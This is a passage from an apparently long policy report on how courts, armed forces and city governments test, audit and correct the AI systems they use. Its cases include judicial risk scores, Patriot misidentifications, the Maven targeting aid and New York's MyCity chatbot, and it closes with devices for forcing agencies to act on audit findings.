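Supporters argue that judges are bad at policing each other. NPR's *Judicial system fails at policing workplace misconduct, study finds* (2024) reports on a 2024 study which found that the courts had no central system for tracking workplace misconduct and that many judges were reluctant to "sit in judgment" of colleagues. Glenn Fine, a former inspector general at the Justice Department and the Pentagon, told NPR (2024) that "self-policing is not working". Fix the Court's *Judiciary IG Bill Reintroduced* (2025) notes that two Republicans, one of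 them Grassley, introduced a nearly identical bill in 2006, so the idea has had bipartisan support.

The federal courts said an inspector general "would be a serious incursion into judicial independence" (JURIST's *Federal courts say judiciary watchdog not needed*, 2006). They argued that Congress already oversaw them and they had their own procedures for ethics complaints. The American Bar Association called the proposal "a frontal assault" on its own mission to protect judicial independence, even after the sponsors had barred the inspector from reviewing the merits of decisions (ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs*). The fear is reasonable, because an investigator with subpoena powers could make life difficult for a judge whose rulings annoyed Congress without formally questioning any ruling.

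The 2025 bill reduces this risk by letting the Chief Justice appoint and dismiss the inspector general, who could not discipline judges or examine anything directly related to the merits of a ruling. But the inspector general would then depend on the head of the institution they oversee. The office could still help check how courts use AI. In Neals's case, an inspector general could have asked who used ChatGPT, whether other chambers had similar problems and how a draft reached the public record. Appeals would still have to correct the ruling itself, because the inspector general could not examine whether it was right.

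The nearest substitute at present is a letter from a senator. Grassley got answers from both judges within about two weeks, but only after the errors had become news.

### What risk scores do for judges

Researchers know more about risk scores than about any other AI in courts, because they can compare a prediction with what a defendant later does. In *Man and machine*, Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi review research on whether these tools predict accurately, whether they predict better than judges, and whether judges decide better with them. A tool can predict accurately but no better than judges do, or predict better than judges without improving their decisions.

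The tools predict reoffending, but not very well. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in one review of past studies. Most studies count arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend partly on where police patrol. Few check whether predicted risks match actual rates, for example whether 10 per cent of people with a predicted risk of 10 per cent reoffend.

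Comparisons with judges give mixed results. The one most favourable to machines comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who built a machine-learning model of bail decisions for research. They found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. In simulations, their model could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. But most courts use much simpler scores. Dane County's, for example, would have led to more needless bail than judges ordered on their own.

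There is little good evidence that the tools improve judges' decisions. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found less incarceration where courts used them, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That would reduce a detention rate of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent, a larger change than the "small" reduction Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dane County's trial found no significant improvement, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects so far are modest at most.

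One reason is that judges often override the scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as reassuring evidence that judges don't defer blindly to software. But a risk score still leaves the judge to write the decision, so the finding is much weaker evidence about a chatbot that drafts an order the judge can simply sign.

Judges are sometimes right to override the tool. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the tool. These judges were less likely than others to release people charged with violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misbehavior. A court could use findings like these to give each judge private feedback. It can see what defendants did after a judge released them against the tool's advice, but not what detained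 defendants would have done if released.

### Checks that courts could run themselves

Disclosure is the simplest check, since a party who knows that AI summarised the evidence can look for what the summary missed. But judges don't disclose which paragraphs a clerk drafted, and Neals noted that ordinary legal research tools now include AI that users can't avoid. If every ruling carried the same notice, readers would ignore it. A more useful rule would require judges to disclose when AI drafted part of a ruling or summarised evidence, and to record routine searches only in an internal log.

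Brazil's courts have adopted something similar. They have about 80 million pending cases and counted 140 AI projects in a 2023 survey. Under a 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but the court's system must record the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Auditors can sample rulings from this record, but someone has to check those rulings to find errors, and there is little evidence yet of what such checks have caught. In a well-known 2023 case, before the resolution, the losing side's lawyer discovered that a federal judge had cited precedents invented by ChatGPT.

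Judges could use such a log to re-decide a random sample of closed cases, without seeing the original rulings or knowing which ones involved AI. This would work best for decisions made on paper, because the reviewers can't hear the witnesses again. Since judges often disagree with one another, the court should compare how often the reviewers disagree with rulings made with AI and with rulings made without it. If those rates were 26 and 18 per cent, a court would need roughly 420 cases of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A national judiciary could manage this with retired judges, but a single court probably couldn't. The judiciary would also have to decide beforehand what to do about serious errors. If it reopened every doubtful civil judgment, nobody could be sure that a case was over, but a court that finds someone is in prison because of a mistake has to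 act on it.

The judiciary could publish the totals without naming judges, to protect them from pressure over individual rulings. It would need to combine the figures for small courts, where readers could otherwise guess which judges' cases they described. Useful totals would include how many rulings involved AI, how often reviewers disagreed with those rulings and how many orders judges withdrew. Federal courts are some way from publishing such totals. The Administrative Office told Grassley that it did not systematically track even how judges respond to AI errors in lawyers' filings.

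Courts can also test tools before judges rely on them. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most capable models. Judges could try a model there on closed cases and then run their own randomised trial, as Dane County did, without letting another branch of government inspect their work.

Checks could start with the software that three federal appeals courts already use to check tens of thousands of filings against their procedural rules. The right answer is usually clear, because a clerk can count pages and look for a missing signature. For a month, clerks could check a random sample of filings without seeing the software's results. They should look especially at filings from people without lawyers, who may miss a deadline if the software wrongly rejects a filing and may not know how to object.

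## Testing AI used by armed forces

Armed forces, unlike courts, have rivals, and an enemy will exploit a faulty weapon more ruthlessly than any firm exploits a competitor's bad product. They still need a substitute for competition, because wars are rare and people have usually died before anyone learns of a fault that appears only in combat. Until then, secrecy keeps journalists, judges and most auditors away from the evidence.

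Combat also exposes only some faults. When an air-defence missile misses, the failure is obvious because the enemy's bomb gets through. But an army whose targeting aid directs a bomb at a family's home may lose nothing militarily and never learn of the mistake. A targeting system's lawful purpose includes sparing civilians, and an enemy has little power to enforce that part of it.

Records of past strikes are poor ground truth. The attacker often has only video from above, which shows that a building collapsed but not who was inside, and the people killed cannot contest the decision. If analysts record unidentified men as fighters, the records will show few mistakes, and a model scored against them will look accurate whether or not it is.

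Armed forces have five main substitutes, which they use in roughly this order.

| Substitute | What happens | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | The builder and the buyer check the system against its specification | Tired users and an enemy who adapts |
| Operational testing | Ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, and an office independent of the buyer judges the results | Very rare failures |
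| Exercise with a free-playing opponent | A red team tries to beat the force that uses the system | Whatever the organisers forbid |
| Monitoring in use | Staff log the system's output and compare it with what they learn later | Errors that leave no trace |
| Investigation after harm | Investigators reconstruct a particular strike | Harm that nobody reports |

### Testing before combat

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the first of these stages. In it, the office responsible acknowledges that the methods are still emerging and that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively. A model that recognises objects in images can meet far more combinations of light, angle, weather and camouflage than testers can try. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, an Air Force general, described an experimental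 model that looked for missiles. On images taken by a different sensor at a steeper angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but rated its confidence at 90 per cent.

Operational testing is supposed to catch such failures by having the troops who will use the system try it. In the United States, this work is overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983 after a series of embarrassing failures, including rifles that malfunctioned in combat, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The office does not buy weapons, so it has no programme of its own to protect. The armed services run most of the tests, but DOT&E approves the plans for systems on its oversight list, judges the results and reports them to both the head of the Pentagon and Congress.

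DOT&E's findings are often unwelcome. Of the 11 systems whose combat effectiveness it could judge in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it rated four effective, four partially effective and three ineffective. Over the previous nine years it had rated 53 per cent effective. Even if that rate hadn't changed, four or fewer of 11 systems would be rated effective by chance about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that weapons are getting worse.

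The quality of the testing is a bigger worry. DOT&E considered the tests fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. In some of the others, troops received the system before any operational test, or the version tested differed from the version in use. Either problem could easily occur with AI software that a vendor updates every few weeks.

### The 2025 cuts

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). He justified the cuts in his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

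GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The cyber team got back to nine of its ten posts, but the land-warfare team had only five of its original 19. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because DOT&E merged entries and kept some programmes under one kind of oversight while dropping another. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

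*Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported in January 2025, before the cuts, that the testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI. In its latest annual report, DOT&E discusses AI mostly as something it needs to get better at testing. It asks for staff with skills in software integration and data analysis to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems", and for simulated ranges on which to test autonomous systems. It also plans to study which expertise the Pentagon's testing workforce now lacks, though the study would have been more useful before deciding whom to dismiss.

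Hegseth's concern about speed is legitimate. A drone that arrives two years late can lead to more deaths than one that arrives on time with faults, and some faults appear only in use. DOT&E itself wants to use data from early deployments in its evaluations. But early deployment works as a test only if troops collect that data. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports for the year, DOT&E could not fully assess the system because early use and early tests had produced too little data. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee classified programmes and those on faster purchasing routes, which are likely to include much military AI.

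### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies each object on the radar, and in 2003 it could fire largely automatically while a crew supervised. During the invasion of Iraq that year, American units used it to engage nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by an Army researcher who had studied the incidents.

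On 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to shoot, and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. An error rate that low is nearly impossible to find by flying test aircraft past a radar, because testers would need about 60,000 passes without an error to rule out a higher rate. They have to rely on simulation, which is only as good as its match with real flights. The one test plan and one broader test strategy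 that DOT&E refused to approve in 2025 both lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had already shown Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers never fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The developers assumed that crews would compensate for the errors, but no test had checked whether they could. The Army had instead trained crews in routine drills, within a culture of "trusting the system without question".

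The electronic system that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones also performed very badly. The Defense Science Board noted that many exercises had already shown this, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to The Register (2004), the British defence ministry blamed a failure of the Tornado's identification system, along with inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology. Hawley is more sympathetic to the crews, who had done what the Army taught them. He has a professional interest in stressing human factors, but the board, most of whose members came from engineering and defence firms, agreed that operators needed more control and better training.

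A test can measure whether crews compensate for the software's mistakes. Suppose software mislabels 100 of 10,000 friendly flights as hostile. Five aircraft are in danger if crews catch 95 of those mistakes, and 80 are in danger if they catch only 20. Testers could insert false labels into a simulator without warning the crews and count how many they reject. Asking the crews isn't enough because, as Hawley points out, operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know". DOT&E does say, reasonably, that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload and frustration.

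The Army tested revised Patriot software in 2006, and Hawley's team took part. Crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and simulated shootings of friendly aircraft were still far too common. The Army's evaluators concluded that current training did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software, but the request to release it mostly did not address these problems. Hawley saw some improvements afterwards, including work on new training methods and a larger command centre to replace the van where two people made decisions alone.

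### Millennium Challenge 2002

Patriot's tests used situations the testers had chosen. A free-playing opponent can look for situations the testers didn't think of, as long as the organisers accept what the opponent finds. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a three-week, $250 million exercise involving 13,500 American service members and a computer simulation. It tested whether superior information and technology could bring a rapid victory in a war set in 2007 against an unnamed enemy that resembled Iraq or Iran. The ideas behind the exercise were similar to those now used to justify AI targeting, though it did not test AI.

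*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes a US military exercise and draws on interviews with most of the senior people involved. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy (red) force. When the American (blue) fleet entered the Gulf, he struck first with missiles and explosive-laden speedboats, and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes. General Buck Kernan, who ran the exercise, had the controllers refloat them.

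Van Riper's own account is *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of it only after an eleven-year declassification request, according to the National Security Archive (2024). He wrote that the controllers' final count was only four ships destroyed, a number they chose so that blue could continue. Red could not start major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because blue lacked the staff to play around the clock. Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than he thought it could have owned by 2007. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, including instructions to switch on air-defence radars so that blue could attack them. Van Riper stepped down as commander.

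The organisers disputed that this amounted to rigging. Kernan told Zenko he had little choice, because the real paratroopers and marines waiting to practise a landing were available for only 36 hours. He had promised "free play" beforehand and later said he regretted the phrase. His deputy denied that anyone had manipulated the results, and General Peter Pace, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, said he absolutely believed the exercise was not rigged. Zenko also thinks popular accounts rely too much on Van Riper, who had opposed the concepts from the start and wanted to discredit them.

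U.S. Joint Forces Command, which organised the exercise, described it in its report as its most extensive and realistic assessment of the concepts so far. Yet, as Zenko quotes it, the command also conceded that it had constrained the red force until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a blue victory. Refloating the ships was a sensible way to let thousands of troops finish their training, but officials were wrong to keep treating the result as evidence for the concepts, which they publicly described as validated.

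An exercise can serve both purposes if the organisers separate them. They could let red play freely first, record the result as final, and then reset the simulation for training. Controllers would log every restriction they placed on red, and someone outside the command would decide what the first phase had shown. Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, learned from his defeat even without such rules. He called it a disaster that had taught everyone a great lesson, and later set up about 20 red teams.

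### Rules for autonomous weapons, targeting aids and chatbots

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive leaves commanders and officials to interpret that phrase. Realistic tests must show that the weapon works against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must also approve most of these weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy head of the Pentagon can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are exempt from the review, and this exemption probably covers weapons like Patriot.

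A program that only recommends targets falls outside the definition, because a person makes the final decision. The most important example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Klare (*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to pick priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign that began in February 2026. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary from Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March. DOT&E's report for the previous fiscal year has no chapter on it.

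When there are thousands of strikes, reviewers may spend little time on each final decision. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Patriot's crews also had formal control. The Pentagon could find out how much control people have over Maven by logging their reviews, as an agency could for résumé screening, and by mixing in staged targets that reviewers should reject.

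The commentary's main criticism is that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Commanders can suspend strikes, and the law of war requires them to take feasible precautions and to cancel an attack if they learn that the target is civilian. But those duties depend on a commander recognising the problem during a war, whereas a required pause would not. The pause might cover only strikes on one category of target, since halting a whole campaign could endanger troops.

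General-purpose chatbots get even less public scrutiny. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models. M-25-21 covers the department's ordinary office uses but exempts AI in national security systems. The department doesn't have to list its individual uses, so outsiders can't check which rules it applies to which tool. An officer who uses a chatbot to summarise intelligence runs much the same risk as a doctor who uses one to summarise an appointment. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published an error rate for either use.

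### What an error rate would measure

Few accuracy figures for targeting aids are public, and those are old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while the Maven software did so about 60 per cent of the time and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has changed since, and a fast, mediocre detector can still be useful if people check what it finds.

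Even a perfect detector could contribute to a wrongful strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe how Maven was used in the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

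If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in deciding that the people in it were a threat. A test that scored Maven on finding vehicles would have counted this as a success. That score is only a proxy. The important measure is how often the whole process, including the commander's decision, leads to an attack on someone who should not have been attacked.

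*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) also examines Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The headline emphasizes the rise in deaths, but that finding comes from a before-and-after comparison, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could account for the rise. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. The evidence therefore counts against claims that AI made targeting more humane, but doesn't show that AI caused the deaths.

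### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Public evidence about the cause varies in strength.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The United States hit the school by accident while attacking a neighbouring base | Sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings | Reported finding, not officially published |
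| Officers used outdated information about the site | The same briefings | Reported finding, not officially published |
| Officials ignored warnings that the data was old | Three anonymous sources | Allegation |
| AI chose the school as a target | No public evidence | Not established |

Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN that a US strike likely hit a school in Iran because of outdated intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as part of a base. A legal analysis by Just Security says that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016, and that anyone could see the school's sports field and public entrances in satellite images.

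Hegseth told CBS in March that the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". His statement is compatible with the preliminary findings, which describe a mistake. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to say whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation. It told The Intercept (2026) that commenting on the findings would be inappropriate.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and CNN both reported the allegation about ignored warnings. The sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had skipped the checks for "expediency". If so, people overrode a correct warning from the software, whereas Patriot's crews trusted a wrong one. A technical test of the software would have found nothing wrong.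 Investigators could learn how common the problem was by counting the strikes that went ahead with such an alert unresolved.

The military could also have looked for this kind of error before the war. Ground truth is generally lacking, but analysts can check fixed sites at any time by comparing a target list with recent images. They could have started with a random audit of a few hundred entries, which would have taken little effort. Finding a school among them would have been a good reason to check the rest.

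### Investigation after harm

Since 2023, Pentagon policy has been to assess reports of civilian harm, including those from outside groups, and to accept those that are more likely than not to be true. But in March 2025, American news organisations reported that the department planned to close the office in charge of that policy. The standard is fair, but it is of little use if investigators look only at the military's own video. They also need survivors' accounts, hospital records and photographs from the ground, which groups such as Airwars collect.

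People outside the chain of command also need to see an investigation's findings. The military began its Minab inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had still not released the results in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the results that month. The Pentagon has good reason to withhold details of its sensors and sources, but it could still publish how old the target data was, whether the software had issued a warning and who had the authority to override it. An enemy would gain little from knowing this.

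## Turning a finding into a correction

Tests had shown that Patriot's software misclassified aircraft before it helped kill three allied airmen, and lawyers had warned against Robodebt's averaging before the scheme began. Competition shows a firm that something is wrong and makes it lose money until it fixes the problem. Pilot programmes, random audits, red teams and complaints can reveal a problem to a public monopoly, but they don't create the same financial pressure to fix it. The monopoly can accept the findings and carry on, as New York City did with a chatbot.

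### The MyCity chatbot

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to tell business owners which city rules applied to them. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. On 29 March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that much of its advice was unlawful. According to its answers, businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes further tests days later, in which the chatbot's answers allowed an employer to fire a worker who complained of sexual harassment and a restaurant to serve cheese that a rat had bitten.

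The mayor, Eric Adams, admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online. He argued that new technology improves when users find its faults, and his chief adviser compared it to the early days of the online map service MapQuest, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the site was a clearly marked beta, or trial version, that had already given thousands of people accurate answers. The city also strengthened the disclaimer to tell visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but when reporters asked the chatbot, it said they could use it for professional business advice.

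Adams was right that some faults appear only in use, but the reporters had found these with basic questions about tips and rent, which city lawyers could have asked before the launch. The disclaimer also left shopkeepers to check the answers, though they were asking because they didn't know the rules.

The city corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December, was the next public test of the chatbot's accuracy. Auditors found that it still gave different answers to identical questions. The technology office replied that the chatbot was over 95 per cent accurate, but it had based that figure on the number of prompts its system recorded, which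 was lower than the number of questions people asked. Using questions asked, the auditors calculated 84.8 to 92.7 per cent for August 2025.

The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August and clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button 70 times, 50 of them down. The office divided the 50 by all the questions and called the feedback about 2 per cent negative, while the auditors divided it by the 70 clicks and got 71 per cent. Neither figure is an error rate, which the city could have measured by checking a random sample of answers.

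The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. One was to red-team the chatbot. The office said it already did this, but its evidence was a one-page summary of a test from 2023. It also had no plans to remove the chatbot's beta label, which had served as an excuse for the errors.

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and announced that month that he would scrap the chatbot to save money. It had cost about half a million dollars, which he acknowledged would do little for a $12 billion budget gap. His spokeswoman told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested the cut. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) records that the city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February. Journalists had detected the failure within six months of launch, but the city didn't act until 22 months after their first report, when a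 new mayor needed savings. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped its welfare model within months of a bad pilot.

### Ways to force a response

Legislators, courts and agencies themselves can make it harder to ignore a finding. Each method below has a weakness that a determined agency can exploit.

| Device | How it forces a response | How an agency can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rule | The agency must suspend the system if errors reach a number fixed in advance | Redefine an error, or grant itself an exception |
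| Expiry date | Permission to use the system ends on a set day unless someone renews it | Renew it every time without new evidence |
| Funding condition | The legislature holds back money until the agency proves a repair | Offer paperwork as proof |
| Deadline for a public reply | Managers must state whether they accept a finding and what they will do | Promise only to study it |
| Tracking of open recommendations | An auditor keeps a public list of unfinished work | Do what the recommendation literally asks and leave the fault |
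| Court order | A judge makes the agency stop or repay | Settle each case before the judge rules |
| Compensation charged to the agency | Errors cost the agency money, as lost customers cost a firm | Contest every claim, or ask the legislature to pay |
| Fallback process kept ready | Managers can switch the system off without stopping the service | Dismiss the staff who know the old process, then argue that there is no alternative |

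Existing stop rules tend to have an escape clause. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Pentagon must end a weapons programme whose unit cost rises 25 per cent above its current baseline or 50 per cent above its original one, unless the Defense Secretary certifies that it is essential and has no cheaper alternative. Secretaries usually certify, and in July 2024 the Pentagon kept the Sentinel nuclear missile after its estimated cost had risen by 81 per cent. The rule still helped by making the department justify the decision publicly and restructure the programme. For AI, M-25-21's deadline of April 2026 led some federal agencies to pause or retire systems, but they did so because safeguards were missing, not because the systems had produced bad results. An agency that wants a stop rule to work should give the power to override it to someone who doesn't run the system, and publish the reasons for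 each override.

An expiry date shifts the burden of proof from a system's critics to whoever wants to keep it. Without one, critics must prove that the system is bad enough to remove. If New York had limited its chatbot's beta label to six months, the technology office would have had to show that the chatbot was accurate enough to continue.

The city also missed a chance to make funding conditional. While rejecting the auditors' advice, the technology office was seeking about $81 million more for the wider MyCity website, on top of the $100 million it had already spent. The city council could have withheld the chatbot's share until an independent reviewer had checked its accuracy. Conditions work best on money for expansion, because cutting the budget of a service people depend on punishes them for the agency's mistake.

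Deadlines do little if missing them has no consequences. A New York law passed in 2025 required the city to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to examine agencies' automated tools and take public complaints. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported no sign of the office, though the budget included $1.4 million for six staff. An agency can also easily meet a deadline for replies without changing anything. The technology office took 11 days to reply to the comptroller's draft with a refusal.

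Compensation comes closest to the pressure a firm faces, provided the money comes out of the budget of the agency at fault. In the United States it usually doesn't, because a standing Treasury account called the Judgment Fund pays most court awards against federal agencies. Since 2002 agencies have had to repay the fund in discrimination and whistleblower cases, and Congress could extend that rule to wrongful automated decisions. But agencies might then fight claimants harder. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting a fixed payment for every wrong decision that a random audit finds, so the agency would gain nothing by contesting individual claims.

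All of these measures are more credible if the agency can manage without the system. New York could do so easily because its ordinary websites were still running, and the chatbot's old page now directs visitors to one of them. A benefits office that has let its caseworkers go may be unable to. It could keep the old process running by having staff decide a random 1 per cent of claims without the software, which would also give it a permanent comparison group.

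### Why "implemented" need not mean "fixed"

By January 2026, federal agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations that GAO, the federal auditor, had made five years earlier, according to the legislative news site Legis1. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* puts the rate at 88 per cent for Veterans Affairs, which still had 207 recommendations open in September 2025, and at 84 per cent for cybersecurity advice since 2010.

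Agencies are much slower with the open recommendations that GAO considers most important. The Department of Labor implemented two of 12 between May 2025 and June 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). Homeland Security implemented five of 39 over a similar period, according to HSToday's *GAO*. These lists contain only advice that agencies have not yet carried out, so the rates will look worse than the general one. Still, five years is a long time for AI. An agency that took four years to act on a finding about a chatbot would count as a success, even though it might have replaced the model twice by then.

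A completed recommendation may also leave the problem in place. GAO testified in 2025 that the Bureau of Indian Education, which runs schools for Native American children, had addressed 28 of 38 recommendations but needed to do more to resolve the underlying problems. Auditors often recommend a plan, a policy or a review because they can verify that an agency has produced one. One such review is the evaluation of chatbot safeguards that Veterans Affairs has promised by April 2027. A closed recommendation may not even have been implemented, since GAO has a category called "Closed – not implemented".

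In November 2026 GAO reported that agencies had acted on its recommendations to improve their oversight of AI. That is encouraging, but it is not evidence that the AI makes fewer mistakes.

Auditors could write more recommendations as results for the agency to achieve. For example, a recommendation might be "reduce wrong debts to below 5 per cent, in a random sample that the auditor draws" instead of "develop a plan to improve accuracy". The agency could then close the recommendation only by making fewer errors. Managers would object, sometimes fairly, that a change in the law or in the mix of claims could raise the error rate despite their work. An auditor can allow for this by comparing the error rate with the rate in cases that staff decide the old way.

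### What buyers of AI did not write down

Firms in a market study each other's failures because repeating them is expensive. Agencies have less reason to, so someone has to require them to. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. GAO's auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, even when they dropped a product.

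The Department of Veterans Affairs tried SoKat, a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. In January 2023 the department retired it before full use because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. That was a good decision, but officials did not record what they had learned, even though the department was buying several other AI products for suicide prevention.

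The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a vendor's model to spot disaster damage in aerial images. Officials noticed that it struggled to distinguish types of dwelling and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. FEMA staff elsewhere who used the same contract could have relied on the model without knowing its weakness. Homeland Security told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA had since retired the tool.

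GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how often such losses occur. Its explanation that no policy required officials to write lessons down is stronger evidence, because it applies to each agency as a whole. M-25-22, the White House memorandum on buying AI, directs agencies to share what they learn through an online repository run by GSA, but the repository will be useless if agencies have no written lessons to share. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, and Homeland Security aimed to do so by July 2026. Error rates and reasons for cancelling would be the most useful entries, but officials have the most reason to leave them out.

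### Comparing offices and vendors

Shared records also make comparison possible, and comparison can supply some of the pressure of competition. The economist Andrei Shleifer showed how in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). Suppose a regulator sets the prices of several local monopolies. If it lets each firm charge its own cost, a firm that saves a dollar has to cut its price by a dollar and gains nothing. Shleifer proposed basing firm i's price on the costs, c, of the other firms. With N firms:

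Price for firm i = (sum of c for all the other firms) ÷ (N − 1)

The firm's own cost does not appear in the formula, so the firm keeps whatever it saves and loses money if it falls behind. In Shleifer's model, identical firms all choose the efficient level of cost, even though customers cannot switch. This result requires that the firms be comparable, or differ only in ways the regulator can measure and adjust for. It also requires that the regulator be willing to let bad performers lose money and that the firms not collude.

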